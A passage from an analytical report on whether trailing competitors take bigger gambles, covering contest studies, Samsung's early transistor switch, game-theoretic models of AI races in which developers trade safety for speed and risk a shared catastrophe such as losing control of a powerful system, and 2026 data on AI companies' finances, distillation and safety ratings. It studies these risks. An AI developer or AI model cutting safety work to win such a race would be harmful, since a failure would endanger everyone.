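| 100 | $8.19 | $11.36 | Stop |

The designer gambles on an original design when the rivals are about as good, and gives up when they are far better. This resembles the race models in which a large gap ends the contest. It is less direct support for the idea that contestants gamble more the further they fall behind. The original design also raises quality by 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for refining, so choosing it does not lower the average. Gross's finding shows that people under pressure try less certain work, but not that they accept a worse average to do so.

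Trying something original also carries less risk in a logo contest than in a firm's research. A failed design leaves the earlier entry in place, but a firm that moves its engineers to an untried technology may lose its position in the old one.

Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall, in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), studied contests in which entrants write programs to make predictions from data, and a public leaderboard displays their scores. A leaderboard might discourage entrants who see that they are far behind, or spur on those who are close. Lemus and Marshall estimated a model from past contests and ran competitions among students, some with a leaderboard and some without. Some players quit when they could see the scores, but the leaderboard improved the results on average. This suggests that an organiser who lets laggards see the gap loses some of them without harming the contest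 as a whole. The study concerns whether people continue, and does not measure how risky their methods were.

### Samsung's early change of transistor

In contract chipmaking, where firms make chips for other companies, Samsung trailed the much larger Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) but changed its transistor design first. For several generations both firms used a transistor in which the gate, the part that switches the current on and off, covers three sides of a thin fin. In a newer design, called gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. This design wastes less power but is harder to manufacture.

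On 30 June 2022 Samsung announced that it had begun producing 3-nanometre chips with the new surrounding-gate design. TSMC kept the older fin design for its 3-nanometre chips, which entered volume production that December, and adopted the surrounding gate one generation later, in late 2025. Samsung, the laggard, thus adopted the less certain technology before TSMC, the leader, as the models predict.

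The early move did not close the gap. Press reports said that too few of the chips on each wafer worked, and Samsung's first phone processor made this way did not appear until mid-2025. The research firm TrendForce estimates that Samsung's share of contract chipmaking revenue fell from about 16% in mid-2022 to about 7% in mid-2025, while TSMC's rose from about 53% to 70%. The new transistor does not account for the whole decline, because Samsung also lost orders for older kinds of chip. In July 2025 Samsung won a contract worth about $16.5 billion to make chips for the carmaker Tesla with a later process, and its experience from the early start may have helped.

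Samsung's own documents suggest a planned step more than a desperate gamble. Its May 2017 roadmap already scheduled the new transistor, then intended for its 4-nanometre generation. TSMC eventually adopted the new design too, so each company was deciding when to switch. In 2022, Samsung justified the change by citing lower power use, higher speed and smaller size. But Samsung was already well behind TSMC in 2017, and a company can plan a gamble years ahead. Samsung switched before TSMC, but the record doesn't show whether it would have waited had it been ahead.

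### Reading risk from the outside

The hardest problem in all these studies is that a weak firm may have no safe option. Suppose a mature drug company can choose between a candidate with a 50% chance of success and one with a 10% chance, and picks the first. A small company has only a candidate with a 10% chance. The small company will appear more willing to take risks, although it had no alternative. Samsung's choice is easier to interpret because the older transistor was available, but researchers rarely know which projects a firm turned down.

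Lists of new products, like the histories of science that Dasgupta and Maskin mention, leave out most failed attempts. Drug trial data reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, stresses that companies choose which compounds enter clinical trials partly on commercial grounds, such as expected market size. The compounds in trials are therefore a selected group, and different kinds of companies may select differently. Guedj and Scharfstein could not find results for some Phase II trials because the companies did not finish them or the researchers did not publish.

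A firm's failure does not show that it took a large risk, because an inexperienced company can fail at a conventional project, just as poor buildings could explain the chicken growers' erratic results. Testing the prediction therefore requires a judgement of each project's odds made before the result was known. *Exploration and exploitation in product innovation* (Greve, 2007) partly addresses this problem by separating shipbuilders' exploration of new capabilities, which Greve regards as riskier, from their use of existing ones. These categories are based on the type of work, not its outcome, but they do not show how likely a firm thought a project was to succeed.

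## Models of AI races in which a gamble can harm everyone

Most of the gambles described so far could harm only the contestant who took them, but a failed gamble with advanced AI could harm everyone, for example if a developer lost control of a powerful system. Even a contestant who is certain to lose the race could therefore be made worse off by gambling. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races since 2016, with either companies or rival states as the contestants.

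Several of these models use the same scale for outcomes. Winning safely is worth 1 to a contestant, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the contestant dislikes losing to that rival. If enmity is 0, the contestant doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a laggard is on course to lose to a careful leader, and a gamble would give it a chance *p* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster. Winning would gain it *e*, and a disaster would cost it 1 − *e*, so the gamble is worthwhile only if

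*p* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *e*)

With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard will gamble only if the gamble is more likely to win the race than to cause a disaster. With an enmity of 0.1, winning must be nine times as likely as disaster. With an enmity of 1, the laggard considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it will accept any risk of disaster for any chance of winning.

A careless leader makes the laggard less careful. If the leader's victory would end in disaster 30% of the time, losing is worth only 0.35 to a laggard with an enmity of 0.5. That laggard will gamble even if its chance of winning is only slightly more than half the chance that its gamble causes a disaster. Dropping out, as Liu's laggard does, would not protect it, because a contestant who leaves this kind of race is still exposed to the disaster.

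### A race that the best score always wins

The best-known model of this kind is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it and restates its rules. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.8, for example, the chance is 20%.

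Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the laggard would not gain by overtaking. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the laggard would need a level below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth less than the 0.2 it gets by losing. In equilibrium the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard chooses 0.2, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

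In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The danger is greatest when the teams are equally capable and disappears once the capability gap is as large as enmity. The trailing team is less careful than the leader whenever there is any danger, but it never wins, so it causes harm only by making the leader take fewer precautions. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range, the average gap between the best two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

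Disaster is certain between evenly matched teams only because, under the model's scoring rule, the tiniest advantage decides the race. Each team keeps cutting its safety work to get ahead of the other until neither does any. Teams in the model also cannot wait until they know more.

### Luck in research and knowledge of the rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise this model by adding luck. Their contestants are two states, and each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

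exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is decisiveness, which is high when better performance reliably leads to victory. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 88% if it is 10, and almost always if it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works.

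The weaker state sometimes wins by luck, so its carelessness now matters. These are the results of solving their formula for a decisiveness of 10 when each state knows both states' capabilities.

| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 35% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 20% | 58% |
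| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 31% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With an enmity of 1, the laggard becomes more careless as it falls behind, because it has nothing to lose and a given cut in safety raises a small chance of winning by a larger proportion. With an enmity of 0.5, it becomes more careful, because the leader is also more careful and the laggard still benefits if the leader wins safely. In both cases, the chance of disaster falls as the gap widens, since the laggard wins less often and the leader is under less pressure to cut safety. But at an enmity of 1 and a gap of 1, the laggard's rare victories still account for more than half of the remaining risk.

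Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider states that don't know each other's capabilities. If capabilities are revealed, states that discover a large gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high.

Even in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's fully decisive race, telling a laggard how far behind it is can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much capabilities vary. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety is that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 33% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities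 between 0 and 1, it is 56% if they are private and 42% if they are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety level affects the danger. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows, because each state's safety effort then protects both, so neither has enough reason to make that effort. In such a race, a trailing state's safety level may greatly affect the danger even if that state will probably lose.

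### Waiting or deploying early

In the models above, a contestant chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn. The draft is marked preliminary, so its details may change, but the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the paper gives the same main findings.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the strongest version of the technology it can build, or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A stronger version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without danger. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version acts first, or chance decides the order if the versions are equally strong.

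The laggard's choice roughly follows the rule given earlier. Suppose the laggard is at the first level, and deploying its only version would succeed 33% of the time, cause a disaster 11% of the time and otherwise achieve nothing. If it would otherwise lose to a careful leader, the gamble is worthwhile when enmity exceeds 0.25. If the chance of success were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to exceed 0.69. A laggard therefore gambles only when it is both hostile enough and likely enough to succeed.

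A numerical example shows why the danger can then fall when the laggard catches up. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and learning is very slow. The leader, at the second level, can choose between two versions:

| Version | Succeeds | Causes disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Weaker | 43% | 1% | 56% |

In equilibrium the laggard deploys its only version. The leader responds with its stronger version because, though hardly more likely to succeed than the weaker one, it lets the leader act before the laggard can win or cause a disaster. The race ends in disaster about 21% of the time. If the laggard reaches the second level, it can deploy the weaker version, which is more likely to succeed than its old technology and much less dangerous. Both states then choose the weaker version, and the chance of disaster falls to about 2%.

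With an enmity of 0.2, the laggard holds back. The leader deploys its weaker version, and the chance of disaster is already about 2%, so the laggard's catching up doesn't reduce it. For other values, a leader facing a cautious laggard doesn't deploy before the third level, and the chance of disaster rises noticeably when the laggard catches up.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who find that a level race is the most dangerous. Their teams can gain speed only by giving up safety, whereas the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model gains knowledge that improves both. A level race is safer only if the laggard catches up by understanding the technology better. Copying a rival's system without learning how to control it would not make the laggard safer.

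Making the technology safer can also lead the laggard to deploy it when it would otherwise wait. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that everyone deploys the strongest version available if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader also waits while it is ahead. Research that reduced the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the total danger. Lower enmity never increases the total danger in their model.

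Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make a race between hostile powers safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice, because reducing enmity may work better and the same help could make a harmless laggard dangerous. They assume that a state's chance of winning with a given version doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is.

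### Races without a leader

Other models start with contestants who are level, so they are less informative about laggards. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A stricter player can loosen its restrictions to match without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium everyone is equally reckless. The player who values victory most determines which levels of recklessness are possible.

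Polborn's players differ in how much they want to win, but none is ahead. If the argument carried over to a race where one player leads, a cautious laggard would have no reason to be more careful than a reckless leader, because its extra care would protect nobody. This assumes that danger comes only from the least careful player; if each careless player added a separate danger, the laggard's care would still reduce the risk.

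Polborn finds that recklessness falls with more than two players, because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion for companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

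When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose every company loses 1 in a disaster, whether or not it raced, and the winner of a race that ends safely earns 0.3. Three equal companies face a 22% chance of disaster if all of them race, and 20% if one leaves. A company that stays wins a third of the races that end safely, so its average result is (0.78 × 0.3 ÷ 3) − 0.22 = −0.142. A company that leaves averages −0.20, so it stays, though all three would be better off if nobody raced.

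The paper's abstract covers the number of companies and their resources, not which one is ahead. In the example, though, a laggard should leave if its chance of winning a race that ends safely is below about 8.5%, because the prize would not make up for the extra danger the laggard creates by staying. A laggard with a better chance would stay in, even if it thought the race was a mistake.

More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of companies. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. This could also apply to a laggard short of computing power, but the researchers' conclusion is about companies in general.

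### A follower that races until it catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, there is a gap between two firms' capabilities, but the firms choose only how fast to work. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. The further that firm rises above it, the more likely a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes.

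The laggard can race without adding any danger, because the risk depends only on the leader's position. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, the laggard always works at full speed. The leader may slow down or stop until the laggard catches up. If they are not too far above the safety threshold by then, both slow to the threshold's pace. The laggard in this model has no risky method to choose and no safety work to skip, so its racing is neither variance-seeking nor corner-cutting.

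Whether the leader slows down depends largely on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example, a leader exactly at the safety threshold is slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will keep racing after it catches up, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by letting it catch up (both relative to the leader's initial rate of profit), so the leader races. If the rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader does better to let it catch up.

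Pacing and constant racing are both possible equilibria when the danger is moderate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and *g* the speed at which safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of constant racing from the threshold as one average rate of disaster. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing together. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and both equilibria exist between them.

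Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time *L*, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of racing progress. Letting outsiders see a firm's unreleased models reduces the temptation to build such a lead.

The assumption that a laggard adds no danger is crucial. Stafford and colleagues instead assume that a laggard's ignorance makes its technology more dangerous. Which assumption fits AI better depends on whether a weaker system is less dangerous because it can do less, or more dangerous because its developer understands it less well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms benefit from the same safety threshold, so a laggard cannot be worse than the leader at controlling its technology.

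### Comparing shared and private risk

To the laggard, a shared disaster is no worse than a private one that does it the same harm. Stafford and colleagues still find that a race with a capable, hostile laggard can be more dangerous than a level race when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. In that case, however, neither state has a reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's disaster, unlike the leader in the example above.

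In Liu's model, the laggard gambles right up to the point of dropping out, because a failure only makes it lose some ground. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard with little chance of winning doesn't gamble at all, because it would risk a disaster worse than defeat. If enmity is close to 1, defeat is almost as bad for the laggard as a disaster, so the risk of disaster barely deters it from gambling.

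All these contestants count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies also counted society's losses, they would find it easier to slow down.

These models also provide little information about the choice between a conventional research method and an untried one. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams trade safety for speed, as do companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck, but states in their model cannot choose a method that makes luck matter more. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment could likewise gamble only by choosing a faster, unsafe option. Stafford and colleagues' model comes closest to including the choice, because a laggard that deploys technology it barely understands accepts a wider range of results as well as more danger. But the laggard's research is no riskier than the leader's.

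This omission matters because *d* in the rule above is zero while a developer is only testing an untried design that may fail to learn. A laggard should therefore test the design if that gives it any chance of winning, however small its enmity. Fear of a shared disaster would restrain it only later, if the design worked and it had to decide whether to release a powerful system without understanding it.

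None of these researchers estimated a model from data on AI developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate theirs with historical cases such as the Manhattan Project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts numbers on a race between three equal laboratories. In its model, without a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of disaster is 75%. With the rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

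Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. He describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates for any laboratory. The laboratories in his model are equal, so the results don't show what a trailing laboratory would do.

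In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, evenly matched teams instead race to certain disaster, because each can still win by doing slightly less safety work. The effect of closing the gap between laboratories therefore depends on whether one of them can then pull ahead.

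In several of these models, the danger of a race with a laggard also depends on enmity, which is how much a competitor would mind if a rival won safely. None of the researchers measured this for any AI company.

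## Whether lagging AI developers face the same incentives, and what they have done

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build the most capable AI models. Their trailing competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), the French company Mistral, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. A trailing developer has the usual incentive for laggards to gamble only if first place is worth much more than the places below it, steady work will not close the gap, and a heavy defeat is little worse than a narrow one. Company accounts, test scores and press reports from 2026 allow a rough check of each condition.

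### What second place earns

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) repeats quarterly figures that The Information obtained. Anthropic's first two quarters in the table are calculated from its nine-month total and third-quarter growth rate.

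| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The two companies swapped places between the first quarter and the second, and in both later quarters the second-place company had almost 60% as much revenue as the first. The true difference is probably smaller. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, Anthropic counts its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

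Second place looks worse on profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with $0.6 billion for Anthropic. Even so, these figures don't indicate a winner-take-all contest. If first place earns 17, second 10 and third 2, the second-place company gains 7 by moving up and loses 8 by slipping, so it has no reason to accept an even gamble. The third-place company gains 8 by moving up and can lose at most 2, so it does have a reason. On today's revenue, developers outside the top two have the incentive to gamble.

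Revenue also follows capability only loosely. In late November, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave both companies a model score of 174 but put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI's may be much lower, since *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) had already corrected that figure to $50 billion in October, and *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported no change two months later.

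The companies may be competing for a later prize that is harder to share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, describes the core of the company's plan as AI that does the research for the next generation of AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without this. If a company expects the first developer to build such AI to stay ahead permanently, it will treat the race as winner-take-all, whatever second place earns today. Whether that expectation is right cannot be determined from any of the accounts.

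### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed in front for about seven weeks. Globaia counts only 12 times the lead passed from one laboratory to another, so some of those changes were companies overtaking their own models.

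Several of the changes in the lead are also too small to be certain. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced o1 as the record holder in March 2025, scored 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so o1 may still have been the better model. In race and tournament models, a contestant's choice depends on knowing who is ahead, which companies this close together often cannot know.

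A large company can catch up without a gamble, as Google did. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 took Google by surprise, and in April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories. It kept building the same general kind of model as its rivals and was setting records within two years. A company that trails by a few weeks still has many chances to catch up, so it should build the best models it can rather than take extra risks.

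Other developers have stayed behind for years. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Eight points in four months is faster than the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, so a follower in 2026 had to improve unusually fast to keep the gap constant.

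In Liu's model, the laggard gambles until the gap reaches a certain size and then quits. These lagging AI developers have neither closed the gap nor quit, which suggests that following is worthwhile even without catching up.

### Copying the leader

Lagging developers can follow the leaders cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation does not show how much they gained. Followers can also learn without breaking any rules, by reading published research, hiring staff from the leaders and studying what a new product can do.

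Copying can keep a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead, because it reproduces what the leader already has. In Cabral's model of research paths, a laggard that earns nothing while behind should therefore never copy. But AI followers do earn money while behind, for example from companies that want to run a model on their own computers. These companies can't do that with the leaders' closed models, so they will accept a slightly weaker one. Copying is a safe option for a follower with such customers, whereas the argument for gambling assumes that laggards have no safe option.

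Leaders and governments can make distillation harder. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over their ability to attack computer systems. Followers need access to a model to distil it, so longer restrictions would widen the gap and, if the theory is right, make unusual methods more attractive to them.

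### Whether investors set a deadline

A trailing hockey team gambles because the game is about to end. The nearest equivalent for a company is when its investors stop funding it. OpenAI is the most exposed of the large developers, since its loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it has delayed its stock market listing until 2027 and is raising money privately, with $11 billion secured so far. That would cover about one quarter's operating loss. EconoTimes adds that the company's fourth quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections.

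OpenAI's investors, however, do not seem focused on the short term. Asianet Newsable reports that Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, told an interviewer that quarterly results matter less than the position in 2030 and beyond. Khosla has a stake to protect, so his comments do not show that other investors are as patient.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the amount due in those 12 months. The founders control 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders cannot force a change of direction. Commitments of this size still create pressure, but mainly to make sales in the coming year, which a conventional upgrade can do more reliably than an untried design.

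The trailing developers with rich owners have even more time. SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, even though $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending went to AI. Meta pays for its AI work out of advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. Of the companies discussed here, OpenAI is therefore the closest to a financial deadline, and it is level with the leader on capability.

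### Who pays when a gamble fails

A dangerous AI system could do outsiders far more damage than its developer could pay for. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton business school professor David Hsu called this a governance issue "with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

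A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability deters small firms less. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and courts make the developer pay as much as it can. A company worth $1.1 trillion expects to lose $5 billion. A company worth $10 billion expects to lose $0.1 billion, although the danger to everyone else is the same. The small company would therefore find the release worthwhile at a fiftieth of the benefit the large one would need.

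This argument applies to Mistral or a new laboratory, but not to all laggards. Investors valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026, and Meta is also among the world's most valuable companies. Either could lose as much as Anthropic. The liability is also untested. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The outcome may show whether developers have to pay for such risks before any catastrophe occurs.

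### Meta after Llama 4

Meta is the best example of how a laggard behaves because it fell behind and then visibly changed course. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Llama 4 was Meta's first model to use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, so a large model costs less to run. DeepSeek and others had already released strong models of this kind, so Meta was moving closer to its rivals' methods, the opposite of what the laggard does in Cabral's model.

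In the months after it released Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival laboratories. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced plans to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and an improved version in July.

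More computers and better-paid staff raise the expected result of the standard method. In the terms of Andrews's model, Meta could afford to pay to learn what the leaders knew, and it did so instead of trying a "crazy" technology.

Meta had an unusual method in house but kept its main effort on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had argued for years that these models will not reach human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to found a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

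Unusually, the gamble Meta rejected is public. Meta may have thought it was too unlikely to succeed, and its researchers may be privately trying unusual ideas in the Muse models. Judging by public information, though, Meta responded to falling behind mostly by spending more.

### Other responses to falling behind

OpenAI trailed Anthropic on revenue from the second quarter of 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI cut prices aggressively and put more effort into agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for customers. Both steps took it into business software, where Anthropic was already strong. In February, OpenAI had also begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described advertising as an undesirable last resort. Price cuts and advertisements are commercial risks that don't involve uncertain research methods.

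xAI took a course that none of the race models include. Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, describes its Grok models as overshadowed by those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's AI revenue nevertheless rose more than ninefold in a year to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the AI division's entire third-quarter revenue.

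In Liu's model, a laggard earns nothing once it drops out. But a laggard that rents computers to the leader earns more when the leader does well, so it has less reason to risk everything on overtaking. In AI race models, this corresponds to lower enmity. Musk is still building AI models, however, and SpaceX may be using the rent to stay in the race longer.

### Companies founded on an untried method

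Like LeCun's company, Safe Superintelligence has bet on a method that the leaders don't use. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. He has said that simply making models larger will no longer bring enough progress and that researchers need new ideas, but he has disclosed little about his own. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product.

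Neither company turned to its method as a gamble after falling behind. Their founders chose the method first and started a company to pursue it, and LeCun held the same view when he worked for one of the richest developers in the world. A fair test of variance-seeking would be a company that used the standard method, fell behind and then moved a large part of its resources to something less certain. The large companies that fell behind responded in other ways.

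New companies may still be part of the explanation. A founder with the standard method and a thousandth of Google's budget would have almost no chance and would struggle to raise money, so founders who do raise it are more likely to have an unusual idea. The effect resembles that of an incentive to differ from the leader, but it comes from investors choosing among people who already hold different views, and no contestant changes its behaviour because it trails. The same difficulty in separating a firm's choice from the kind of firm it was arose in the studies of disk drives and cancer drugs.

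### Safety ratings and capability

A panel of experts grades AI companies twice a year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The maximum score is 4. The table shows the scores reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), alongside each company's rough position in the race.

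| Company | Safety score or place | Position on capability | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | At or near the front | Founders left OpenAI partly over safety |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | At or near the front | Largest consumer product |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | At or near the front | Owned by Alphabet |
| Meta | Fourth | Behind | Income from advertising |
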